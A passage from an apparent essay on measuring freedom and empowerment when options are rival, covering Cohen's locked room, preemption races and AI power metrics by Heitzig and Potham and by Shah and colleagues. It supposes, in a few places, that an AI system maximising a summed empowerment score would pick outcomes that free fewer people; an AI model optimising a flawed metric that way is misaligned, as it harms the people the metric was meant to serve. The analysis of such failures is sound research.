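| 2 | 1 | 8 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two departures each lower the total by only 1 bit, because everyone still inside could be the next to leave. The third lowers it by 8 bits, so a system that maximised the total would have a reason to leave the last key unused. The joint figure falls more evenly, by about 2 or 3 bits each time.

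Stormwater's *California Water Rights Law Reaches 100-Year Milestone* (2014) recounts that before 1914, people in California could start a claim to water simply by diverting and using it, and that disputes were common. An early claim still ranks above a later one. A newcomer in the nineteenth century therefore had the option of acquiring a senior right to an unclaimed stream, but only until someone else claimed it.

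People who see that an option will vanish may hurry to take it, even if they would be better off waiting. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes a firm that earns extra profit if it adopts a new technology before its rival, but may pay less to adopt it if it waits.

Suppose a licence to run a ferry goes to the first firm that builds a terminal. The licence earns its holder £10 million a year until it expires in 15 years. Building the terminal costs £180 million today, and the cost falls by £30 million a year until it reaches £30 million in year 5. Ignoring interest, a firm with no rival would build in year 5. It would earn £100 million over the remaining ten years and pay £30 million to build, for a profit of £70 million.

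Now suppose there are two such firms. If one plans to build in year 5, the other can build just before and take nearly all of the £70 million. The first firm can respond by planning to build slightly earlier still, and so on until halfway through year 2, when the licence is worth £135 million and the terminal costs the same amount. Building any earlier would lose money. One firm gets the ferry, but neither makes a profit, because building too soon has used up the £70 million.

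If coming second is worth something, firms have less reason to move early. Suppose the losing firm can earn £30 million by supplying the winner. Being first is worth less than that until the end of year 3, so before then a firm would rather be second. At the end of year 3, being first is also worth £30 million, so neither firm does better than the other.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that the threat of being overtaken equalises profits when there are two firms. In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates in advance and end up adopting at different times. Fudenberg and Tirole let firms react to each other as time passes. They found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may hold back and adopt together later, which is the best symmetric outcome for them. First-mover options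 can therefore lead to a race, but they don't always.

Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that the equalising result can fail with more than two firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, found that intuition from the two-player case can mislead when there are more players. In patent races, a rival may drop out almost at once. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to deter competitors, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind could still leap into the lead. A firm that cannot catch up has an option to win only in the sense that the leader might stop trying.

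Empowerment measured in bits does not reflect what a race costs. Until one of the ferry firms builds, each has 1 bit, and the pair has 1.58 bits because three outcomes are possible. These figures are the same whether the winner will keep £70 million or nothing.

### More people and more supply

The excess grows with the number of people in all three examples, but at different rates:

| Example | Excess for 2 people (bits) | 10 people | 100 people |
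|---|---|---|---|
| A stock of 10 units, any amount each | 0.87 | 17.1 | 300.5 |
| A strict ranking, any rank each | 1.00 | 11.4 | 139.6 |
| One key, leave or stay | 0.42 | 6.54 | 93.3 |

In a large group, each additional person adds about 1 bit to the excess from the key and about 1.44 bits to the excess from the ranking. For the stock, the added excess approaches 3.46 bits per person, because everyone shares the same 10 units. These rates depend on how many options each person has as well as how rival the options are, so the table does not show that stocks are generally worse than rankings. The number of places in the ranking grows with the group, and the joint figure rises from 21.8 bits for ten people to 525 for a hundred. With one key, the joint figure for a hundred people is only 6.66 bits.

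Adding to a shared stock removes the excess if there is a limit on how much each person can take. With 20 units in the tank and a limit of 10 each, Ann and Ben can choose freely, and all 121 pairs of choices are possible. With 15 units, 106 of the pairs are still possible, and the excess is only 0.19 bits. But if each could always take the whole tank, a bigger tank would not help. The excess would rise from 0.87 bits at 10 units to 0.99 bits at 100, because either person could still leave the other with nothing.

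Extra supply can't create a second first place in a strict ranking, but people can set up more rankings. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), a paper on why some positional competitions are worse than others, includes a model of how supply responds to the prices of positional goods. If the ten candidates sit a second, unrelated exam, the excess doubles to 22.9 bits, because each exam has its own impossible combinations. But two candidates can now each come first in an exam, and with ten exams all ten could, so winning is no longer a rival option for people who only want to win one exam and don't mind which. The extra exams make no difference to anyone who wants to come first in a particular one.

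Adding resources can remove the excess from some first-mover options but not others. In the locked room, ten keys would remove all of it, because people there just want to get out, and one person's leaving would no longer stop another's. If each wanted to be the first one out, only one could succeed, even with ten keys.

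## Whether counting incompatible options is a mistake

Philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about whether ten people in a locked room with one key are less free than ten people with ten keys. Measuring the excess does not settle this, because both sides agree about which combinations can occur. Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares two rooms. In one, whoever leaves locks the other nine in for good. In the other, all ten can leave one after another. Nobody leaves either room, although each person could. If a society's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom, and a member's freedom is what that person could do, the people in the two rooms are equally free. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to stop adding up individual freedom or measure it differently.

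### Cohen's argument

G. A. Cohen developed the case of the locked room in several papers, including *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). A gaoler has rigged the door, and Cohen assumes that nobody goes for the key. The argument has four steps:

1. Each person is free to leave. Anyone who picked up the key and took it to the door would get out, because nobody else is trying to.
2. Each person has this freedom only on condition that the others do not use theirs. Once Ann has left, Ben cannot.
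3. So the ten cannot all leave. In fact, no two of them can.
4. The group is therefore collectively unfree to leave, although every member of it is individually free.

"Each can leave" and "all can leave together" are different claims, so accepting the first and denying the second is not a contradiction. Let $L_i$ stand for person $i$ leaving and $\Diamond$ for "it is possible that". Then $\Diamond L_i$ is true for every $i$, while $\Diamond (L_1 \wedge L_2 \wedge \dots \wedge L_{10})$ is false. Similarly, any of ten runners might win a race that only one can win. A critic has to deny either that everyone really is free to leave or that the impossibility of all leaving is a further kind of unfreedom.

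Cohen used the argument against defenders of capitalism who said that workers are free because any of them could work their way out of the working class. He granted that each worker might be free to leave, because there are more routes out than workers trying to take them. But the workers could not all leave, since that would abolish the working class and capitalism with it. Cohen concluded that they are "an imprisoned class" even if each of them is free to escape. He also used the point against the claim that workers are responsible for their own position, since a worker who values solidarity may not want a way out that only a few can take.

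Suppose a town has 1,000 workers and 50 openings to start a business, and 20 workers apply. Thirty openings are left, so any of the other 980 could still take one. But at least 950 people will remain workers whatever anyone does. The summed total is 1,000 bits, and the joint figure is about 282.

George Brenkert attacked the step from spare routes to individual freedom, and Cohen (1985) restated and defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* The step does need a further premise, that each worker could take one of the spare routes. Thirty spare openings mean that somebody else could leave, but they are no use to Ann if each requires a loan and no bank will lend to her. If only 100 of the workers could get a loan, the total would be 100 bits, not 1,000. The mistake in counting 1,000 would lie in the individual scores, not in adding them up.

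### The telephone objection

Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen on Proletarian Unfreedom*, argues against Cohen from the view that capitalist institutions best promote freedom. Gray separates three claims in Cohen's work: that private property makes workers unfree, that workers suffer collective unfreedom, and that capitalism forces them to sell their labour. Only the second claim concerns options that people cannot all use. Gray objects that a telephone system cannot carry calls from all its subscribers at once, yet nobody thinks this makes them unfree as a class.

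The objection also counts against using the excess to measure what is wrong with a situation. The calculation for a telephone exchange with 1,000 subscribers and 50 lines is the same as for the town with 50 openings, and it gives an excess of about 718 bits, or 0.72 bits per subscriber. The excess in the locked room is 0.65 bits per prisoner, so by this measure the subscribers would be slightly worse off than the prisoners.

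Cohen could accept that the subscribers are collectively unfree to call all at once and add that this hardly matters. According to Gray's notes, Cohen approved of Jon Elster's remark that such structures "pervade social life". But if collective unfreedom is everywhere, finding it in capitalism is not enough to criticize capitalism. Cohen would also have to show that leaving the working class resembles leaving a cell more than making a phone call.

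### Carter's defence of the sum

The philosopher Ian Carter, author of *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), thinks a group's freedom is just the sum of its members' freedom. He thinks whatever is true in claims about collective unfreedom can be restated in terms of individuals. Each person in the room is free to leave, but nobody is free to leave while another person also leaves. Each person individually has that unfreedom, so there is no need to count a separate unfreedom for the group.

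Carter has independent reasons for describing options as combinations of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains the problem of laws that punish an act without physically preventing it. A driver who faces a £70 fine for parking on the pavement can still park there but can no longer both park there and spend the £70. Carter therefore measures overall freedom by the combinations of acts open to a person, and the fine reduces it by removing some of those combinations.

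The same method can be tried on a room with two people and one key. Ann and Ben can each leave or stay, which gives four combinations, but the single key rules out both leaving. Ann's list therefore has three entries, worth 1.58 bits, whereas two keys would give her four entries, worth 2 bits. Each person's individual score now reflects the loss.

But Ann cannot bring about all three of those combinations, because Ben decides whether he leaves. Her list contains everything that could happen to the two of them, which is the joint feasible set. Ben's list is the same, so adding their scores counts the joint figure twice, giving 3.17 bits. With ten people, each list contains all eleven possible patterns, and the sum is ten times the joint figure.

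Ann's list could instead include only what she can bring about, given how the others are behaving. In Cohen's room the others are all sitting still, so Ann can either leave or stay while they stay. She would have the same two options if there were ten keys, so her score would not reflect the loss. Carter's measure also gives more weight to freedoms a person is more likely to have, but this makes no difference here. Schmidt, following Matthew Kramer, notes that neither counting combinations nor weighting by probability can distinguish the two rooms when nobody leaves.

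| What each person's list contains | Sum with one key (bits) | Sum with ten keys (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Own acts, with the others staying | 10 | 10 |
| Own acts combined with anything the others might do | 34.6 | 100 |

So Carter is right that a statement about individuals can express the group's unfreedom, but separate measurements of individuals may not detect it. The sum ranks the rooms correctly only when each person's list already contains what everybody can do together, and then the sum is just the joint figure multiplied by the number of people.

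The method works better for workers than for prisoners. In Carter's account, a worker who wants to move up usually has to work harder and live more cheaply than someone already well off who wants to stay so. That rules out many combinations of acts, and the attempt may still fail. Workers therefore have less individual freedom than the well-off, even if each could in principle move up. Carter adds that, if Marxists are right, workers also have a collective freedom, because together they could overthrow capitalism.

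### Ten freedoms and one departure

Carter's other argument for summing is directed at Hillel Steiner, who holds that the total amount of freedom in a society never changes. Steiner reasons that if the available space and objects are fixed, one person can gain freedom only when another loses it. Carter thinks this confuses the number of actions a world can contain with the number of freedoms it can contain. Cohen's room allows only one departure, but ten people can each be free to leave it.

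In *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt (2013) quotes Carter's example of a room with ten spaces, each big enough for one person. Someone alone in the room can use all ten. If two people split the room down the middle, each can use five. If they share it, each can use nine, because the other person takes up only one space at a time. Sharing therefore gives each of them more freedom than dividing the room.

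Each person has 2.32 bits in the divided room and 3.17 in the shared one, so the sum rises from 4.64 to 6.34. The joint figure also rises, from 4.64 bits (5 × 5 = 25 possible arrangements of the two people) to 6.49 bits (10 × 9 = 90 arrangements). Counting joint outcomes therefore supports Carter against Steiner, and someone can reject the plain sum without believing that total freedom is fixed. In the shared room, the sum is slightly below the joint figure because each person's score leaves out the space where the other is standing.

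Carter's distinction explains why ten statements about what people could do may all be true even when fewer than ten of those things can happen together, but it doesn't settle what the count is useful for. A count of ten freedoms to depart is correct, but it would be the same whether only one of the ten people could leave or all of them could.

### When one person's list depends on others

Economists have met the same difficulty in the capability approach, Amartya Sen's way of judging how well off people are. A person's capability set contains the combinations of things the person can do or be. Kaushik Basu's *Achievements, capabilities and the concept of well-being* (1987) and Basu and Luis Felipe López-Calva's *Functionings and capabilities* (2011) are the standard references for the point that this set depends on what other people choose.

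The set of options open to person $i$, $C_i(a_{-i})$, depends on everyone else's choices, $a_{-i}$. Ben's set is {leave, stay} if the others stay and {stay} if Ann leaves. Markets produce the same dependence less visibly. One family can rent a seaside cottage in August at the advertised price, but only because most families have other plans. If every family in the country tried to rent one, the price would rise until most of them could not afford it.

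The total therefore depends on a prediction about behaviour as well as on the room and the key. If everyone is going to stay, each of the ten has two options when the others' choices are held fixed, and the total is 10 bits. If Ann is going to leave, only she has two options, and the total is 1 bit. Counting only the options a person has whatever the others do would remove this dependence, but then nobody in Cohen's room would count as having a choice about leaving.

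This weakens one defence of the 10 bits but does not refute it. The ten scores are consistent with one another because they all describe the same moment, with the same people sitting still. But they describe only that moment, and the total drops by nine tenths when one person makes a decision, so it is a poor measure of how much freedom the room provides.

### Schmidt's answer

Kramer tries to defend the sum by describing each act together with its effects. With ten keys, Ann can leave without trapping anyone. With one key, she loses that option and gains the option of leaving and trapping nine people. She still has two options, but Kramer also weighs options by their quality. Leaving harmlessly is worth more than leaving and trapping others, so each person is less free in the room with one key.

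In a 2013 thesis, Schmidt accepted this solution and attributed any remaining unease to a failure of imagination, since it is hard to picture a prisoner who sees an unused key and does not intend to take it. By 2020, Schmidt thought the solution solved only half the problem. Kramer's measure reflects how Ann's departure would affect the others, but not how much Ann depends on them.

To separate the two, Schmidt imagines an innocent person in a cell with nine convicted criminals. If any prisoner leaves, the criminals still inside will serve the sentences they deserve, but the innocent person, if still inside, will stay for life. The innocent person has to wait two hours before using the door. Leaving would wrong nobody, so Kramer's measure deducts nothing. Yet for those two hours, the innocent person's chance of avoiding life in prison depends on all nine criminals choosing to stay.

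In his 2020 answer, Schmidt keeps the rule that a society's freedom is some aggregate of individual freedom, but changes the account of individual freedom. He keeps the rule because it is simpler than the alternatives, and because freedom matters for what it does for individuals, who can use it to pursue and change their own plans. He also argues that liberals have reason to be wary of collective freedom, because Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers could invoke it to justify coercing the people they claim to free.

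His last reason is that anyone who adds the freedom of groups has to say which groups count. One person may belong to a social class, a religious community and a community of hip-hop fans, and share a surname with thousands of strangers. This is a serious problem for a measure that gives each group its own entry, but less serious for the joint feasible set, which covers everyone concerned at once without separate entries for groups. Somebody still has to decide who counts as concerned, for example whether to include the gaoler.

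Schmidt draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory for his account of individual freedom. In this theory, one person dominates another if they have the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other does not control that power. The power reduces freedom even if its holder never uses it. A slave whose kind master permits everything is still unfree, because the master could withdraw permission at any time.

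Each prisoner has this kind of power over the other nine, since leaving would take away nearly all their options. The loss therefore lowers every individual score, so their aggregate is lower with one key than with ten. Schmidt thinks people can dominate one another, so the prisoners' equal power does not change this result.

How much freedom a person loses depends on how many options another person could remove, how effectively they could do it, and how well the person at risk can control that power. Schmidt describes this control as possible before, during and after the interference. A friend may be able to visit you, but you can shut the door, ask her to go, or rely on the police if she breaks in. Ann cannot reverse Ben's departure or hold him accountable for it. She can prevent it only by leaving first, which would lock up Ben and eight other people. Schmidt compares her to a woman who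 can stop a man from humiliating her in public only by shooting him.

This also gives Schmidt an answer to Gray. A stricter rule, on which people are free to do something only if they could all do it together, distinguishes between the two rooms but counts telephone subscribers as unfree too. Schmidt's account does not, because one caller can do almost nothing to interfere with another. Blocking the network would take many callers acting together, and subscribers rarely organise to do that. The network also gives people far more options than it puts at risk.

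### Where domination and the excess come apart

The earlier proof that no formula can recover the joint figure from separate scores does not apply to Schmidt's answer, because it concerned scores that hold other people's behaviour fixed, whereas Schmidt asks what would happen to Ann if others changed their minds. But domination and the excess can each occur without the other.

Suppose one of the ten cooks in separate kitchens has a valve that could cut off everyone's gas, but never uses it. All 1,024 patterns of cooking and not cooking can still occur, so there is no excess. On Schmidt's account, the other nine have lost freedom, because they can cook only as long as that cook lets them.

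The larger bank, with 1,000 depositors and enough cash for 300, is the reverse case. The excess is large, but no single depositor can do much to stop another from withdrawing money. Pettit would probably find no domination among the depositors, because each only wants their own money, and he does not count dependence on several people whose preferences concern something else. Schmidt doubts that this distinction is exact. But he finds no unfreedom in the telephone network because no individual has much power and the users don't act as one. That reason applies equally to a bank the day before a run.

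Schmidt's account therefore explains what is wrong in Cohen's room better than the excess does, because it identifies who is exposed to whose power. It is less helpful for losses that many people cause together, each by a small amount. Schmidt also offers no formula for combining the number of options with the strength of other people's power over them, so his account can rank the two rooms but can't give a total for either.

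### When the plain sum is good enough

The best argument for leaving the sum alone is that ability concerns what someone could do. Ann can swim even if the local pool is too small for everyone in town who can swim. Nobody corrects a count of swimmers for the size of the pool, so a count of people who could leave a room may seem to need no correction either. People also want different things at different times, so nobody would have attempted most of the impossible combinations.

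The point about wants is partly right, and it explains why Gray's telephone example is persuasive. Callers, like the bank's depositors on a quiet day, rarely all want service at once, and a caller who finds the lines busy can try again later.

Suppose that each of the ten people in the locked room has a 1 in 20 chance of wanting to leave on any given day. Over 90 days, each has a 99% chance of wanting to leave at least once, but the key will have let out only one person. Low demand on any one day protects people who share something that becomes available again after use, but not people who share something that can be used only once. People in a locked room are also likely to want the same thing, particularly if there is a fire.

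So this defence relies on how often people's wants conflict and whether an option becomes available again after someone uses it, and the sum includes neither. Someone who defends a particular total by pointing out that demand is low is already considering what people can do together, not just the total.

The individual scores are enough to describe each person's position. They correctly show that Ben could leave today if nobody else did, and they would show that an eleventh person, chained to the wall, could not. A doctor, a charity or an assistant helping one person needs this kind of information. Adjusting Ben's score to account for the other nine people might hide that the door is open to him now. An average of the scores is also harmless as a description of a typical person's position, as long as the assumption about everyone else's behaviour is stated with it.

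The plain sum can mislead when it is used to compare societies. Imagine two towns of 1,000 people in which each person can choose whether to see a doctor today, provided the others stay at home. One town's clinics can see 1,000 patients a day and the other's can see ten. Both towns have a plain sum of 1,000 bits, but the joint figure is 1,000 bits for the first town and about 78 for the second. On a day when eight people are ill, all of them can see a doctor in either town. In an epidemic, nearly everyone in the second town goes without one. The plain sum can still rank societies whose members do not compete for anything, and it correctly ranked Carter's shared room above the divided one. But a researcher would have to examine the joint possibilities to know whether a given comparison was reliable.

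A measure has to meet a higher standard as a machine's target than as a description, because the machine will change the world to raise the number. Schmidt's thesis makes a similar distinction, accepting that a society's freedom is the sum of individual freedom but arguing against maximising that sum. Extra freedom does more good for someone who has little than for someone who has a lot, and it may be unfair to impose heavy losses on a few people to raise the total. Schmidt therefore combines maximising with a concern for fairness. Both objections would apply even if no two people's options ever clashed.

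Rivalry can also lead a system that maximises the sum to choose an option that frees fewer people. Suppose the system can either put one shared key in the locked room, which any of the ten people could use, or give nine of them a personal key each and the tenth person nothing. With the shared key, each of the ten could leave if the others stayed, so the total is 10 bits. The personal keys give 9 bits, so the system would choose the shared key, even though it can free only one person and the personal keys can free nine. Somebody might prefer the shared key for the sake of the tenth person, but a plain sum doesn't depend on how the bits are distributed. The shared key has the higher total only because the sum counts the same way out ten times.

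## Adjusting each person's count for competition

The shared key adds 10 bits to the total because each of the ten scores is calculated as if the other nine people will leave the key alone. A researcher can keep one score per person but change that assumption, so that an option counts for less when other people might take it. How much less depends on what the researcher assumes those people will do.

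### The chance of attaining a goal

Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power already includes an adjustment of this kind. The calculation starts from a list of goals a person might have. A goal is a condition of the world, such as Ann being outside, and a person has attained it in any state where the condition holds. The AI system does not need to know anybody's actual goals, but it needs a model of how each person would behave if they had a given goal, including the mistakes they would make.

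For each goal on Ann's list, the system finds her chance of attaining it if she pursues it while everyone else pursues goals of their own. It doesn't know what those goals are, so it averages over all the ones they might have. Let $C_h^g(s)$ be the chance that person $h$ attains goal $g$ starting from state $s$. It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal, and 0 if the world has reached a final state without it. Otherwise it depends on the chance in the next state, $s'$:

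$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything uncertain, including other people's goals. The factor $\gamma_h$ is less than 1, so an early success counts for more than a late one. Without that factor, $C$ is the probability of attaining the goal.

Ann's expectations about other people also matter, because they affect what she tries. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham keep these expectations separate from the system's own. The system uses Ann's expectations to predict what she will do and its own to judge whether her action will work.

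Heitzig and Potham set six conditions for $C$, and the first includes averaging over other people's goals. The theory therefore assumes the allowance for competition rather than deriving it. More than one formula meets these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

### From chances to a group total

A person's power combines the chances for all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

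A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, and a larger $\zeta$ makes unreliable options count less. Suppose Ann can choose between two certain outcomes, while Ben can choose one of two coin tosses, which have four different outcomes in total. Ann has 1 bit. Ben can attain any of four goals with probability 1/2. If $\zeta$ were 1, he would also have 1 bit, because $\log_2(4 \times 1/2) = 1$. With $\zeta = 2$, he has 0 bits, because $\log_2(4 \times (1/2)^2) = 0$.

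Heitzig and Potham derive the form of this equation from conditions that a measure of power should meet. For example, shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires $\zeta > 1$. The logarithm comes from requiring a person's power to add up across activities that do not affect each other.

Heitzig and Potham argue for setting $\zeta$ to 2 by comparing two extremes. Someone who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes scores $\log_2 k$ bits. If chance picks one of the $k$ outcomes whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is negative. They regard these cases as opposites, with all the power held by the person in one and by nature in the other. The two scores are equally far from zero only if $\zeta = 2$. The argument concerns one person facing nature, so it gives no particular reason why squaring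 is the right penalty for competition.

The group figure is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Each person's term in the sum shrinks as that person's power grows, so the largest terms come from the people with the least power. The parameter $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects them. With $\xi = 1$, the value in the 2025 paper, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit. With $\xi = 2$, even gains to three such people are not enough, and with $\xi = 3$ neither are gains to seven. Losses are easier to offset among people with many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if $\xi = 1$ and $k$ is large, two extra options for someone with $k$ options outweigh another person with $k$ options losing one. Someone with $2k$ options would need five extra to outweigh the same loss.

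If $n$ people all have the same power $I$, the formula reduces to $P = \xi I - \log_2 n$. Ten people with 1 bit each have a $P$ of −2.32 when $\xi = 1$. Heitzig and Potham interpret negative values as a measure of disempowerment. A comparison with the joint figure has to use the sum of the individual powers, because $P$ does not estimate how many bits the group has.

### Applying the measure to the locked room

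Suppose each person in the locked room has two possible goals, to be outside and to be inside, and there is no discount for delay. When we average over the others' goals, each of the other nine tries to leave with probability 1/2. If several people try, a lottery decides who gets the key.

Ann can certainly stay inside. To find her chance of leaving, suppose for a moment that all $n$ people, including her, try with probability $p$. Somebody tries with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and then exactly one person leaves. Everyone is equally likely to be that person, so Ann leaves with probability $\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)/n$. She can leave only when she tries, which happens with probability $p$. Her chance of leaving when she does try is therefore

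$$C = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}$$

For ten people and $p = 1/2$, this is 0.20. With $\zeta = 2$, Ann's power is $\log_2(1^2 + 0.20^2)$, or 0.056 bits, and the ten people have 0.56 bits in total.

Multiplying $C$ by $n$ gives the sum of the ten chances, $\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)/p$. The results depend heavily on $p$:

| Probability that each other person tries | Ann's chance of leaving | Sum of the ten chances | Sum of the ten powers (bits) |
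|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.14 |

Only one person can leave, so a sum of chances above 1 counts the same exit more than once. The sum exceeds 1 unless everyone is certain to try, because each chance assumes that one person will definitely try and the others only might, which cannot be true of all ten people at once. Discounting still removes most of the double counting when demand is high. The discounted sum cannot exceed $1/p$ however many people there are, whereas the undiscounted sum grows with every person added.

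Squaring then moves the figure in the opposite direction. An equal share of one exit would be 0.10 per person. At $p = 1/2$, Ann's chance of 0.20 is twice that share, but its square, 0.04, is less than half of it. The total is 0.56 bits, far below the 3.46 bits in the joint feasible set. At $p = 0.1$, the total is 5.1 bits, which is too high. The total matches the joint figure when $p$ is about 0.16, but only because the errors cancel there.

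Unlike the plain sum, the measure ranks the rooms correctly. Ten people with a key each would have 10 bits in total, compared with 0.56 if they shared one. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ is −3.32 with no key, −3.27 with one and −2.32 with ten.

The value of 1/2 for $p$ comes from the list of goals, not from anything the prisoners have done. Suppose the list instead included one way of leaving and nine ways of staying, each with a different song for the prisoner to hum. Then $p$ would be 0.1, and Ann's chance of leaving would rise from 0.20 to 0.65, although nothing about the room or the people had changed.

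Heitzig and Potham recognise this kind of problem, warning that measures of power become distorted if the list splits some goals more finely than others, and that people could manipulate the list. They consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the separate list but makes the result depend on how finely the system's model divides the world into states. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely a person is to have them and updating the weights as the system learns. In the room, such weights could replace the assumption that half the prisoners want to leave.

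### Ten unreliable doors

If there is no key and each prisoner instead has a private door that opens one time in five, independently of the others, Ann's chance of leaving is again 0.20. Each prisoner's power differs from its value in the room with the key only in the fourth decimal place. The individual powers still total about 0.57 bits, and $P$ barely changes whatever the value of $\xi$.

If all ten people try to leave, exactly one gets out with the key. With the doors, two get out on average, and at least two get out 62% of the time. The chance that the doors let all ten out is about one in ten million.

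The doors give the group less control over who leaves. With the key, the ten people can agree on who will leave and be sure that it happens, but nobody can rely on a private door. If everyone's actions together count as one choice, the group has 3.46 bits with the key and only 1.14 with the doors. The key is therefore better for giving the group control over the outcome, though the doors are better for getting as many people out as possible. The individual powers don't show which option is better for either goal.

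Ann's chance is 0.20 both with the key, where she fails because somebody else got out, and with the private door, where she fails through bad luck that neither helps nor harms Ben. Changing $\zeta$ or $\xi$ would not distinguish these cases, because the formulas use only each person's individual chance.

Heitzig and Potham's "Individualism" axiom requires $P$ to depend only on the individual powers. In a footnote, they mention the alternative of also measuring the collective power of groups.

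### Other people as noise

Another way to allow for competition, which needs no list of goals, is to keep empowerment as the individual measure but treat other people's actions as noise that obscures each person's influence. Shah and colleagues borrow their method from the interference channel, an engineering model of several radio transmitters that each send to their own receiver and interfere with one another. An agent's actions are the signal, and its own future state is the receiver.

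In the simplest case, two agents each control one number, and each agent's actions also affect the other's number. The first agent's empowerment in bits is

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{11}^2\, v_1}{\sigma^2 + g_{12}^2\, v_2}\right)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ measure how much the two agents vary their actions, up to a fixed limit. The coefficient $g_{11}$ is the strength of the first agent's effect on its own number, $g_{12}$ is the strength of the second agent's effect on it, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the first agent's sensor. If the signal $g_{11}^2 v_1$ is 15 and the sensor noise is 1, the first agent's empowerment is 2 bits without interference. Interference of 4 from the second agent reduces it to 1 bit.

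Shah and colleagues' agents can act in many ways over a period of time. Each agent has a limited amount of effort and puts most of it where its actions stand out best from the noise. But this changes the noise the others face, so the algorithm recalculates each agent's best division of effort in turn until the divisions stop changing. The result is the Nash equilibrium described earlier. The method is approximate because it treats actions as small pushes away from the path the system would otherwise follow.

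The same idea applies to the locked room. Suppose an observer sees only whether Ann gets out, and each prisoner chooses a probability of trying for the key that makes their own outcome as informative as possible. In the symmetric equilibrium, each prisoner tries with probability 0.38 and has a 26% chance of getting out if they try. That gives 0.15 bits each and 1.5 bits in total, which is below the joint figure of 3.46 bits, as the ordering proved earlier requires. But ten private doors that each opened 26% of the time would give the same total, so treating other people as noise doesn't distinguish rivalry from bad luck either.

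#### Pendulums and a flock

In Shah and colleagues' simulation of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each agent can turn only its own pendulum. When both agents maximised their own empowerment with a torque limit below about 0.5, neither pendulum got upright. When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone.

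The second simulation has a flock of 125 agents. They move at the same constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' headings, but each can also steer. When the agents do not steer, the flock settles on a shared direction and their average empowerment falls steadily. When each agent steers to maximise its own empowerment, the average stays much higher and the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions.

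Agents in the flock interfere mostly with others nearby. One agent's average effect on another is about 700 times weaker when they are between 1.8 and 3.5 units apart than when they are closer. A calculation for a large group can therefore ignore most pairs, which matters because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 100 in which all the other members maximised one leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose as it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. These simulations show that the method can track changing interference even in a fairly large group. The paper reports only individual and average empowerment, so they do not show how close the sum comes to what the group could do together.

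#### Which behaviour counts as noise

The equilibrium assumes that the prisoners behave oddly. They go for the key 38% of the time because an observer then learns the most about their actions, not because they want to leave 38% of the time. Heitzig and Potham make a similar objection to empowerment in general. They argue that the behaviour that maximises it serves no purpose of the person's own.

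In *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2021) uses people's expected behaviour instead. He imagines a policy maker who must choose between institutions without knowing what people want, but with information about how they will act. A person's freedom is the information their strategy carries about their own outcome, and the policy maker adds this up across people. Rommeswinkel offers this measure as a solution to a problem the economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised in 1994, that each person's set of options depends on what others choose.

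Rommeswinkel gives the example of buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. When a driver told a black passenger to give up her seat to a white passenger, she could yield or refuse. The law did not require her to yield, but the driver could have her arrested if she refused. A simple count would give her two options. Only a handful of women refused, and Rommeswinkel takes the rarity of refusals as evidence that the institution gave passengers little freedom.

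In the locked room, if each person tries for the key half the time, this measure gives 0.11 bits per person and 1.1 bits in total. But in Cohen's version nobody ever tries, so nobody's strategy carries any information, and the total is 0 bits whether there is one key or ten. The approach that reveals the bus passengers' lack of freedom also gives no credit for options that people don't want. Rommeswinkel's measure describes the roles in an institution and is not meant to measure how free a particular person is, so this result matters less for its intended use than for a count of what the ten prisoners could do.

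Treating others as noise also understates what people can achieve by cooperating. In the earlier game, Ann and Ben open one of four doors by picking the same number. If both pick at random, each has 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit, compared with 2.32 bits if they have a plan. Ben's choice counts only as noise in Ann's score, although she can't open any door without his help.

Information also doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Suppose someone swaps the labels on two buttons, so that a prisoner who presses "leave" stays locked in and one who presses "stay" has to go. An observer could still work out from the result what the prisoner wanted, so the information is 1 bit, but a prisoner who trusts the labels won't get what they want either way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this kind of relabelling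 to show that, although high goal-attainment power guarantees that behaviour reveals at least a certain amount about a person's goal, revealing a goal does not guarantee any ability to attain it.

### Options that nobody else can block

The most cautious correction counts only guaranteed options, meaning outcomes that a person can secure whatever others do. Game theorists have a standard way to describe such guarantees, called an effectivity function. For each group of people, it lists the sets of outcomes into which that group can force the final result. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) uses effectivity functions to study committees.

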